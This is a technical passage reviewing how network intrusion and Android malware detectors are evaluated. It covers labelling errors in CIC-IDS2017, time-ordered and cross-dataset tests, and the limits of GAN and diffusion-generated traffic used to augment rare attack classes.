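All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 took place on one day. Campos merged them into a single class and treated each of the five tools as a separate campaign. One tool, Hulk, floods a server with requests, while another, Slowloris, opens connections and keeps them alive by sending very little. A detector trained without Slowloris has to recognise it from floods such as Hulk's, which look very different. He merged password guessing against two services in the same way, and the model that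 had to name the attack labelled only 0.5% of these flows correctly. Campos regards this as a conservative test of whether a detector recognises a category of attack rather than a tool.

The port scan is a more extreme case. Campos merged it with "infiltration", which took place on a different day. According to the counts, the merged class consists of 36 infiltration flows and about 158,800 port-scan flows. With the port scan held out, the detector had to learn the class from 36 flows of a different attack. Unsurprisingly, the model that had to name the attack found none of the class. Port scans are 29% of the attack flows in the dataset. If the detector that only separated attacks from benign traffic also missed them, they account for over half of its misses.

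Some attacks, including the botnet and the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) flood, appear in only one campaign. Campos excluded them when the model had to name the attack, but the published balanced accuracy is consistent with the other scores only if they were included when the model had to separate attacks from benign traffic. They make up 24% of the attack flows, and when their day was held out, the detector had no examples of them to train on.

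The test therefore underestimates how often a detector would recognise a second run of the same attack with the same tool. It is more realistic for an operator who expects attackers to change tools. But it is too easy in other ways, because the held-out campaigns ran on the same testbed, in the same week and against the same machines as the rest.

### Errors in CIC-IDS2017 and their repair

The corrected version scored so much higher because errors in the original made the task harder. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced many of these errors by reading CICFlowMeter's source code and examining the packets by hand.

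The largest error is that CICFlowMeter ended a flow at the first packet with a FIN flag. Under TCP, each side sends a FIN when it has no more data to send, and the connection closes after both have done so. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset. Their features depend on the attack tool, so a random forest could learn to distinguish the fragments of different attacks without learning anything about the attacks.

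The dataset's makers labelled flows by address and time, so any connection between an attacker and a victim during an attack counted as an attack, even if it carried no data. For example, the botnet's controller rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines, but these attempts were still labelled as attacks. The Hulk attack was also faulty, because the version the makers ran asked the server to close each connection instead of keeping it open, which defeats the purpose of the attack.

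Engelen and colleagues repaired the data in two steps and trained a random forest on a 75/25 split after each. They first joined the fragments to their connections, then relabelled attack flows in which the attacker sent no data as "attempted" and counted them as benign.

| Class | Flows before | Flows after both steps | F1, original | F1, fragments joined | F1, attempts relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
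| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average did not move, although the F1 for the botnet rose by 39 points. (The paper's table gives 447,362 attempted flows, which is exactly the number of benign flows lost in the first step. The counts for each attack imply about 9,100.)

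Part of the gain in botnet detection comes from the new definition of an attack. Joining the fragments left 2,208 botnet flows, of which 1,470 were failed connections and were relabelled as benign. The final detector found about 99% of the remaining 738. If the failed connections still counted as signs of infection and the detector flagged none of them, its recall would be about 33%, compared with 40% before the relabelling. Engelen and colleagues chose their definition because a detector that judges each flow alone cannot link an empty connection to a larger attack. An operator looking for infected machines may well want an alarm on repeated failed connections.

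*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks that the dataset's makers carried out but did not label. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined both CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018. Campos used their corrected version of the 2017 data.

The unlabelled attacks probably explain much of the difference between 0.596 and 0.949. The corrected version has 230,869 flows in the merged infiltration class, about 72,000 more than the port scan accounts for. Pekar and Jozsa list mislabelled port scans among the original errors, so most of these flows are probably scans that were labelled benign in the original. A detector trained on the original without the labelled port scan would then have learned to classify scans as benign. When it was tested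 on the day of the unlabelled scans, each scan it detected would have counted as a false alarm. XGBoost's best result on the original data implies about 65,500 false alarms, some of which may have been correct detections. The corrected data contain scans from more than one day, so a detector can be trained on one day's scans and tested on another's.

Flawed data can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Rosay and colleagues also rebuilt the flows with a new tool, and the scores of all the algorithms they tested improved significantly. But Pekar and Jozsa found that a random forest scored about equally well on all five of their versions. Both results are compatible with the table above, in which the weighted average stays at 0.99 while the scores for some rare classes change completely. If a random split lets a detector memorise even the errors, the overall score is a poor test of whether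 the data are sound.

The repairs also have side effects. Pekar and Jozsa report that two corrected versions contain single flows with over 100 FIN or RST flags (RST aborts a connection). They add that commercial flow meters end a flow at the first such flag, as the original tool did for FIN. A detector trained on the corrected flows could therefore receive flows that were constructed differently when a company connects it to its own equipment.

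### Another network

Every network has its own users, layout and services, so the same attack with the same settings can look different on two networks. To test this, Campos trained models on one of the two CIC datasets and tested them on the other, using only the features and labels the datasets share. The false-positive rates below are calculated from his precision and recall and the size of each class.

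| Training data → test data | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 → 2018 | Random forest | 0.683 | 10.8% | 0.897 | 0.776 |
| 2017 → 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.367 | 7.1% | 0.877 | 0.517 |
| 2017 → 2018 | XGBoost | 0.235 | 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.381 |
| 2018 → 2017 | Random forest | 0.401 | 8.4% | 0.538 | 0.459 |
| 2018 → 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.633 | 32% | 0.325 | 0.430 |
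| 2018 → 2017 | XGBoost | 0.295 | 21% | 0.256 | 0.274 |

No model did well in both directions. XGBoost raised almost no false alarms in one direction but flagged a fifth of the benign flows in the other. If one flow in 1,000 were an attack, every model except XGBoost in the first direction would have a precision below 1%.

Campos concludes that precision holds up when models train on the 2017 data and are tested on the 2018 data, but falls when the two are swapped. For the random forest, the class mix explains the fall, because attacks are 58% of the 2018 flows, after he reduced the benign traffic, but only 20% of the 2017 flows. The forest's false-positive rate was lower when it trained on the 2018 data, even though its precision was worse. The other two models did perform worse when trained on the 2018 data.

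A company would face a larger change than this, since the same institute built both datasets and used largely the same attack tools. Errors in the original 2017 data also affect the results in both directions.

### One source for each class

A dataset can cover several sources and still mislead if each class comes mostly from a different one. Arp and colleagues found this in AndroZoo, a public collection of over 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of all the apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores. Researchers who sample malware and benign apps without regard to origin will therefore get malware mostly from Chinese stores and benign apps mostly from Google's.

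Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google's store. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store to the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on each dataset with the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

| Score | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google malware |
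|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

With Drebin's features, the detector missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores and 154 of every 1,000 from Google's store. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points because benign apps outnumber malware ten to one. One of the five features that pointed most strongly to a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

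This shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Google screens the apps in its store, so the malware that gets through may be harder to recognise than malware elsewhere. However, a detector trained on the mixed dataset could score below 0.846 on Google's store, because it would meet malicious apps containing the address it had learned to associate with benign apps. The detector that scored 0.846 had trained on malware from that store.

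### One period

Malware changes over time, so a detector's training data grow old. A random split hides this, because it gives the detector examples from every period, including ones later than the apps in the test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for testing malware detectors:

1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
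2. Within each stretch of the test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can separate them by age, for example by whether an app uses a function that Android introduced only recently. The same should hold for the training set.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers chose 10%.

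They applied the rules to two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. MaMaDroid models the order in which an app's functions call one another. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in an extended version with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, using Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin. In the last row of the table, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested only on later ones. All figures are F1 scores, with 10% malware in both the training and test sets.

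| Test design | Drebin, to 2016 | MaMaDroid, to 2016 | Drebin, to 2018 | DeepDrebin, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Training apps not all older than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Time order kept | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Keeping the time order lowered scores by 33 to 51 points compared with cross-validation. Breaking the second rule, by taking benign and malicious apps from different dates, did not always raise the score. On the longer period, Drebin scored 0.30 with different dates and 0.47 with the same dates. A detector that has learned to judge apps by age can be wrong about most apps if the ages in the test set follow a different pattern.

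Breaking the third rule can hide the decline completely. When both sets were 90% malware and the time order was kept, Drebin's F1 on the shorter period was 0.94, but flagging every app as malware would give an F1 of about 0.95 on such a test set. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a score for detectors that decay. They measure F1 separately in each month of the test period and take the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that a perfect detector has 1:

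AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Here f(k) is the F1 score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. If F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, AUT is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a deep-learning detector 0.64. Drebin was better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the choice between them depends on how soon the operator can retrain.

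The low scores come from detectors that trained once, on apps from 2014, and then ran for two or four years without an update. An antivirus company that retrains every month would see a smaller decline, and Kan and colleagues conclude that regular retraining is necessary. The scores may still be too high, because both versions of the study left out apps that only one to three virus scanners flagged. These apps made up 13% of AndroZoo at the time of the first version and about 9% at the time of the second. Arp and colleagues advise against removing apps with uncertain labels from test data.

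The three rules do not solve the problem of repeated campaigns. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested a time-ordered split on the corrected CIC-IDS2017, training on the earliest 70% of each attack family's flows and testing on the latest 30%. A random forest, XGBoost and a small neural network still detected 99.5%, 99.8% and 96.2% of the attacks. Most of these families consist of one or a few runs within a single day, so the later flows came from the same runs as the earlier ones. The benign traffic did change over time, and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate gave 1.4% to 1.6% on the later flows.

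### Attacks that nobody recorded

The same study tested detectors on attacks absent from the training data. It removed one of six attack families at a time, retrained four detectors on the rest, and measured how much of the missing family they caught at a false-positive rate of about 1%. It also blended flows from two known families, with weights between 0.3 and 0.7, much as SMOTE blends two attacks of one class.

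| Share of attack flows detected | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, random split | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Blends of two known families | 94.8% | 93.4% | 90.8% | 70.6% |
| Family absent from training, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The averages hide large differences between attack families. All four detectors caught every flood launched from many machines, probably because the training data still contained similar floods from single machines. It contained nothing closely similar to port scans or password guessing. XGBoost found 10% of the port scans and 4% of the password guessing, and the neural networks found at most 7% of either. Some results changed greatly when the experiment was repeated with other random samples. The random forest caught over 80% of the unseen port scans in two of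 five runs and about a quarter in the other three.

Oversampling cannot make up for an attack that is missing from the dataset. SMOTE creates points between known attacks, where the detectors already raise an alarm most of the time, so these points carry no information about an attack with different features. Suppose the training data contain floods, with thousands of packets in a few seconds, and password guessing, with dozens of packets in a few seconds. Every weighted average of these flows also lasts only a few seconds, so SMOTE will never produce a slow data theft that lasts for hours. Copying examples and raising the class weight don't help either, because both require at least one example of the attack.

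Oversampling cannot add a second campaign either. If a dataset has one campaign of 5,000 flows, oversampling the class to 50,000 adds flows with the same tool, settings and victim. Engelen and colleagues point out that the CIC-IDS2017 documentation does not specify whether the dataset's makers varied the attack tools' settings, so even its larger classes may each represent a single configuration.

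The reliability of a recall estimate for new attack campaigns depends little on the number of flows. If a detector catches all five held-out campaigns, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar campaigns it would miss is still 45%, whether the five contain a hundred flows or a million. Lowering that limit to 10% requires about 29 campaigns without a miss, but CIC-IDS2017 has only five for its best-covered kind of attack.

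## Network traffic produced by generative models

SMOTE can only place new attacks on straight lines between known ones. A generative model learns what a set of flows looks like and then turns random numbers into new flows, so it can reproduce irregular patterns that interpolation misses. It still learns only from the recorded flows. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) lists several uses of these models, including filling in missing values and producing traffic that evades detectors. Making extra training examples of rare attacks is the use that most affects reported scores.

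### How a conditional GAN makes a flow

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a record, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a record is real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label such as "port scan", so researchers can ask for a particular attack. Training repeats these steps thousands of times:

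1. Draw real flows x with their labels y from the training set.
2. Give the generator random numbers z and the same labels, which yields generated flows G(z, y).
3. Adjust the discriminator D so that it gives real flows higher probabilities and generated flows lower ones.
4. Adjust the generator so that the discriminator gives its flows higher probabilities.

Both networks work on the same quantity, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers:

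average of log D(x, y) + average of log(1 − D(G(z, y), y))

If the discriminator scores real flows 0.9 and generated flows 0.2, the sum is ln 0.9 + ln(1 − 0.2) = −0.33. If it scores every flow 0.5, the sum is 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39. For a given generator, the optimal score for a flow is p / (p + q), where p and q measure how common such a flow is among the real and the generated flows. This score is 0.5 for every flow only when the two distributions are the same.

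Flow records contain both numerical measurements and categories. A neural network that can output any number could produce an invalid value such as protocol 11.5, as SMOTE can. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (Mu, Shi and Dogan, 2026) avoids this by using one kind of generator output to pick a legal value for each categorical field and another to produce the numerical features.

### How a diffusion model makes a flow

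A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Sánchez-Carballo, Melgarejo-Meseguer and Rojo-Álvarez (2026), in *Latent Diffusion for Internet of Things Attack Data Generation in Intrusion Detection*, built one called LaDIS, with a separate model for each attack:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses records and rebuilds them, turns each flow into a short list of numbers. The list had 8 numbers for three of the four attacks they studied in detail and 28 for the other.
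2. The program mixes random noise ε into the list z₀, which gives z_t = √a_t × z₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε. Over 500 steps, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With a_t = 0.64, a value of 1.5 and noise of −0.5 give 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9.
3. A second network receives the noisy list and the step number and learns to predict the clean list, here to get from 0.9 back to 1.5.
4. To make a new flow, the program starts from pure noise, predicts the clean list, moves a small step towards it, and repeats this through all 500 steps. The autoencoder then turns the result into a flow.

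LaDIS saves time by working on short lists. It made 10,000 flows in about three seconds, while TabDDPM, a diffusion model that works on full records, took 11 to 15 seconds.

### What can go wrong

The generated flows may be copies. Both kinds of model try to match the training flows, and nothing matches a finite set better than the set itself. For a diffusion model, the prediction with the smallest average error is a weighted average of the training records z_i:

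prediction = Σ w_i z_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖z_t − √a_t z_i‖² / 2(1 − a_t))

As the noise shrinks, the closest training record gets all the weight, so a perfectly trained model would only reproduce flows from its training data. It generates new flows only because the network learns this rule imperfectly. Small training sets are easier to memorise than large ones. Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues made 270,000 keylogging flows from 1,178 real ones, about 229 for each. Mu and colleagues made 10,000 records of U2R attacks, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights, from 52 real ones.

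A generator may also produce only some kinds of attack, which researchers call mode collapse. A GAN can lower its loss by repeating a few flows that the discriminator rates as probably real. Mu and colleagues report that four GANs from earlier studies collapsed in their experiments, and they left these out of their comparison. The remaining results therefore overstate how reliably such models train. Diffusion models can miss variety too. LaDIS's flows for one kind of TCP flood covered only 40% of the real ones.

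Generated flows may also break the rules of network protocols. Liu, Tayeen and colleagues warn that statistical similarity does not guarantee realistic behaviour, which also depends on protocol rules, timing, the purpose of the attack and the layout of the network. As with SMOTE-NC, each field of a flow can be valid while the combination is impossible. LaDIS leaves out columns that can be calculated exactly from others and calculates them afterwards. This prevents errors such as a rate that contradicts the duration, but it can't repair relations that nobody has written as a formula.

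A generative model reproduces the gaps and faults in its training data. If the data contain only one run of a password-guessing tool, the generator produces more flows like those in that run. A generator trained on the original CIC-IDS2017 would also learn the two-packet fragments that CICFlowMeter created by mistake. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* that a generator may even amplify duplicates, outdated attacks and simulation artefacts.

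### Measuring resemblance

Researchers use fidelity measures to compare generated records with real ones. The simplest measures compare one feature at a time. One example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the two datasets. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Other measures compare the correlations between pairs of features, or the distances between generated records and their nearest real neighbours.

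Coverage, which the LaDIS study calls recall, is the share of real flows that lie within the neighbourhood of some generated flow. Neighbourhoods are larger when the generated flows are farther apart, so a generator that scatters its flows widely can get high coverage. TabDDPM's flows for one spoofing attack covered 98% of the real ones, but the typical generated flow was 73 times as far from its nearest real flow as real flows were from each other.

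A real-or-synthetic classifier uses all the columns. Researchers train it on a mix of real and generated records and measure its ROC-AUC on records it has not seen. A value of 0.5 means that it cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can. For a flood by the Mirai botnet, LaDIS reached 0.50, yet the largest error in a correlation between two features averaged 1.24. An error above 1 is possible only if the real and generated correlations have opposite signs. The flood's flows are nearly identical, so these correlations may depend on a few unusual flows. Still, an ROC-AUC of 0.5 does not prove that the generated data reproduces every relation between features.

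### Training on one kind of data and testing on the other

Fidelity measures do not show whether a detector can learn from the generated data. Three tests check this by varying the data used to train and evaluate the detector.

| Test | Training data | Test data | Usual abbreviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real on real | Real | Real | TRTR |
| Train on synthetic, test on real | Synthetic | Real | TSTR |
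| Train on real, test on synthetic | Real | Synthetic | TRTS |

Suppose the real test set contains 500 password-guessing flows and 500 data thefts, and the generator has learned to produce only password guessing:

| Test | Recall on password guessing | Recall on thefts | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRTR | 99% | 80% | 89.5% |
| TSTR | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| TRTS | 99% | None in the test set | 99% |

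The synthetic test set gives the best score because the generator left out the thefts, which are hard to detect. A researcher who tested only on synthetic data would report 99% for a detector that finds 89.5% of the real attacks.

Synthetic data can pass all three tests even if the real data are flawed. Suppose the time-to-live counter identifies every attack, much as it often did in the recordings behind KDD99. A good generator reproduces this pattern, so a detector that checks only this field scores 100% on all three tests, and the real-or-synthetic classifier can do no better than guess. On a company's network, where attackers' packets have different time-to-live values, the detector finds no attacks. Testing on another network would expose the flaw, but improving the generator would not.

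### Eleven generators on the same data

Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning*, ran all of these tests on about 170,000 flows from four public datasets, with 43 types of attack. They trained eleven generators and gave each a quality score that averaged how well it reproduced single columns and the correlations between them. They kept four that reached 65% on this score and 95% on a check of data types and ranges. Their detector, a random forest, had a recall of 95.6% when trained and tested on real data.

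| Generator | Quality score | Real-or-synthetic ROC-AUC | TRTS recall | TSTR recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN (a conditional GAN for tables), with a mixture model | 98.9% | 0.64 | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Diffusion model built on XGBoost | 99.9% | 0.65 | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| DistilGPT2, a small language model | 99.9% | 0.64 | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| PATE-CTGAN, a GAN with privacy protection | 65.0% | 1.00 | 0.02% | 3.6% |

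PATE-CTGAN's flows were useless for training, but tests for equal averages (p = 0.99) and equal covariances (p = 0.14) found no significant difference between them and the real data. CTGAN's flows failed the covariance test (p = 0.002) but were as useful for training as those from the best two generators. One of the seven rejected generators had a quality score of 83%, but nobody tested whether a detector could learn from its output, so these results don't show how quality scores between 65% and 99% relate to detection.

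ROC-AUC also depends on the classifier. The values in the table come from a random forest. Logistic regression scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the three best generators, but this is weak evidence that their flows are realistic, because logistic regression also had a recall of only 7% at identifying the attacks in the real data.

The three successful generators may have succeeded partly by copying their training data. Zarkadis and Douligeris divided each generated flow's distance to its nearest real flow by its distance to the second nearest, so a low ratio means that the flow is close to one particular real flow. The average ratio was about 0.61 against the training set and 0.72 against the test set, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. The forest's recall was also slightly higher on generated flows than on real test flows, as would be expected if many generated flows were close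 to its training data. Near-copies would pass TSTR easily without adding information, and none of the three generators produced a better detector than the real data did.

### Training on synthetic traffic alone

A generator that works on one dataset can fail on another. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) replaced the training data with synthetic flows to train detectors without using original evidence. They tested XGBoost on real flows from three datasets. The third, Kitsune, has only seven features in their version. F1 scores here are averaged over attacks and benign traffic.

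| Dataset | Features | Average KS statistic | F1, real training data | F1, synthetic | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 78 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The published scores imply that the detector trained on synthetic UNSW-NB15 data found 20% of the attacks and flagged about 16% of the benign flows, so it was barely better than guessing. On Kitsune, it found every attack but also flagged about 94% of the benign flows. The KS statistic did not reveal this problem, since its best (lowest) value was on Kitsune.

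Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to the number of features and recommend the method for datasets with at least 30 numeric ones. UNSW-NB15 has 45 features by their count, most of them numeric, so the method should have worked there. They also name the generator as CTGAN in one part of the paper and as a Gaussian copula, a simpler statistical model, in another, which makes the cause of the failures harder to find.

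Adding synthetic flows to real ones lowered F1 on CIC-IDS2017 from 0.97 to 0.87. The paper attributes the drop to the class mix, because 78% of the combined training set was benign, compared with 60% of the synthetic set. But CIC-IDS2017 is about 80% benign, so this explanation is doubtful unless the real training data had been rebalanced too.

They treat the moderate KS values as confirmation that the synthetic data protect privacy. But the KS statistic compares columns, not records, so a dataset could contain exact copies of many real flows and still have a KS value of 0.38.

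### Partial and full balancing

Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues tested how much synthetic data to add. They grouped flows from three datasets of connected devices into benign traffic and four families of attack: floods, botnets, reconnaissance and stealthy attacks such as spoofing and keylogging. They trained detectors on the real flows alone, with half of the gap to the largest class filled by LaDIS, and with the whole gap filled. Their rule gives these training sets:

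| Class | Real flows | Synthetic flows, partial | Synthetic flows, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Floods | 150,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Botnets | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Reconnaissance | 60,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Stealthy attacks | 20,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |

The test set contained only real flows in their original mix. The researchers ran each design five times with XGBoost and with TabNet, a neural network for tabular data.

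| Detector | Balanced accuracy, real only | Balanced accuracy, partial | F1 on the two rarest families, real only | F1 on the two rarest families, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Fully balancing the classes did not improve XGBoost further and made TabNet substantially worse, especially on the rare families. The researchers conclude that synthetic flows should enlarge rare classes without making all classes the same size. The right amount probably depends on the detector and the data, so it is best chosen using validation data.

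Part of the gain could come from the changed class mix. Partial balancing raised the ratio of stealthy attacks to benign flows from one in ten to more than one in two, which lowers the effective threshold for predicting that class. Class weights would have much the same effect, but the researchers did not test them.

The generators also had more real data than the detectors. By the paper's counts, the researchers trained the generators on about 147,000 real stealthy flows, about seven times the 20,000 in the detectors' training set. The synthetic flows may therefore carry information from real flows that the detectors trained only on real data did not have. A fairer test would train the generators and detectors on the same 20,000 flows, because in a true shortage no others would be available.

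The researchers assigned flows to the training and test sets at random, except that they kept identical flows in the same set. Similar flows from one attack campaign could therefore appear in both sets. The researchers state that the results do not establish performance on new networks or new kinds of attack.

### Attacks that the generator never saw

Mu and colleagues tested whether generated flows help neural networks detect attacks absent from training. They removed one attack class at a time from NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 or CIC-IDS2017, trained five kinds of neural network with and without generated flows, and measured how well each detected the missing class. On average, generated flows raised ROC-AUC by 3.9 points and recall at a 5% false-positive rate by 4.8 points.

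Results vary widely around these averages. ROC-AUC fell in 7 of the 30 combinations of detector and missing attack, and recall fell in 8. The table shows some of the largest increases and decreases, with the standard deviation over 20 runs. DNN is a plain network with two layers, LSTM is a network designed for sequences, and CNN-BiLSTM combines two kinds of network.

| Missing attack | Detector | ROC-AUC without generated flows | ROC-AUC with them | Recall without | Recall with |
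|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan (CIC-IDS2017) | DNN | 0.81 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.16 | 18% ± 14 | 4% ± 10 |
| Denial of service (UNSW-NB15) | LSTM | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.02 | 5% ± 11 | 29% ± 1 |
| Denial of service (UNSW-NB15) | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 9% ± 2 | 16% ± 6 |
| Denial of service (CIC-IDS2017) | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.61 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 1% ± 1 | 10% ± 6 |

With generated flows, the DNN ranked port scans little better than chance. For the LSTM in the second row, ROC-AUC fell while recall at 5% rose, so whether it did better or worse depends on the measure. Each of the 20 runs retrained the detector, apparently on the same set of generated flows, so the standard deviations may understate how much the results would change if the flows were generated again.

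Mu and colleagues suggest that generated flows mainly widen the region around known attacks. That would help detect a missing attack that resembles a known one, but would do little for one that resembles normal traffic. With the 5% false-positive rate, even their best recall on a missing attack, 72.5%, would give a precision of about 1.4% if one flow in 1,000 were an attack.

Overall accuracy can also rise while a rare attack becomes harder to detect. When the LSTM classified NSL-KDD attacks by type, with every class present in its training data, adding generated records raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 79.6%. But its F1 on U2R, which had 52 real training examples, fell from 0.36 to 0.09. Only 67 of the 22,544 test records are U2R, so they barely affect overall accuracy.

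### What accuracy leaves open

Most studies of GANs in security report accuracy. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues reviewed 289 publications, 231 of which contain original experiments. The review first appeared in 2025, and a later revision covers work up to June 2026.

| Reported in the 231 experimental studies | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 202 | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 64 | 28% |
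| Comparison with another method | 207 | 90% |
| Ablation (removing one component to measure its effect) | 31 | 13% |
| Repeated runs | 16 | 7% |

Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues point out that a detector can have high accuracy and still miss rare attacks. They add that detection scores do not show whether generated data are faithful or private, and that a test on known types of attack does not show whether a detector will recognise new ones. They also note that, without an ablation, a gain may come from a better classifier, other features or a changed class mix rather than the GAN.

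The reviewers wanted to compare results across studies and found 150 pairs that seemed to share a dataset and a measure. None of the pairs matched in both data split and preprocessing, so the reviewers did not calculate an average effect. Their counts are limited because they could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they sought. Only 38 of the 231 experiments used GANs mainly to add training data. In most of the others, the GAN was part of the detector.

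### When generated traffic is useful

The strongest evidence for generated traffic in these experiments is a gain that moving the detection threshold cannot explain. On UNSW-NB15, adding generated flows raised the share of attacks that Mu and colleagues' CNN-BiLSTM detected from 29% to 78%, while the share of benign flows it correctly classified rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.6%. Lowering the threshold would have raised false alarms along with recall, and it would not have produced their gains in ROC-AUC. But they compared their method only with untreated data and other GANs, so class weights, SMOTE or plain copying might have achieved as much.

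Sánchez-Carballo and colleagues compared LaDIS with other generators on resemblance but tested only LaDIS's flows for detection, and only against no augmentation. A fuller comparison would train the same detector on the same real flows in each of these ways and score it on the same real test set:

- no augmentation, with the usual threshold
- no augmentation, with a threshold chosen on validation data
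- class weights
- copied attacks or SMOTE
- generated attacks, with several runs of the generator

Generated traffic can also stand in for real traffic that its owner can't share. If a detector trained on synthetic flows does nearly as well on real ones, as happened with CIC-IDS2017, other researchers can work with the synthetic set. Before sharing it, the owner has to check it for copies of real records. The test on real flows failed for UNSW-NB15 and Kitsune, so the owner also has to repeat it for each new dataset.

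For rare attacks, generators have as few real examples to learn from as detectors do. Seven of the eight LaDIS generators each learned from at least 69,000 real flows, and an operator with that many examples of an attack may not need synthetic ones. U2R has only 52 examples, which gives a generator little to learn from, and the LSTM became worse in that case.

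## Synthetic examples in detectors of vulnerable code and malicious text

Synthetic network flows can contain impossible values, such as 11.5 packets or a rate that contradicts the duration. Synthetic code and text rarely contain such errors, since a function written by a language model usually compiles and a phishing e-mail written by one reads well. But both have stylistic traits, such as typical variable names, many comments or sentences of similar length. If most examples of one class come from a generator and most examples of the other do not, a detector can separate the classes by style without learning what makes code or a message dangerous.

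Suppose a company trains a phishing filter on 5,000 phishing e-mails written by a language model and 5,000 genuine e-mails from its employees' inboxes. The filter learns the model's style and scores 99% on a random split. After deployment, employees and customers write 20% of the legitimate mail with help from the same model. If the filter flags 90% of that mail and 1% of the rest, its false-positive rate is about 19%. It also misses phishing that people wrote themselves. A random split can't reveal either fault, because the training and test sets come from the same two sources.

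### Hand-made test programs

Early detectors of vulnerable code learned mostly from example programs in collections such as Juliet and SARD, which were built to test tools that search code by fixed rules. *VulDeePecker* (2018) presented the first such detector based on deep learning. The detector was trained on code from SARD and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and the paper reported that it missed far fewer flaws than other tools.

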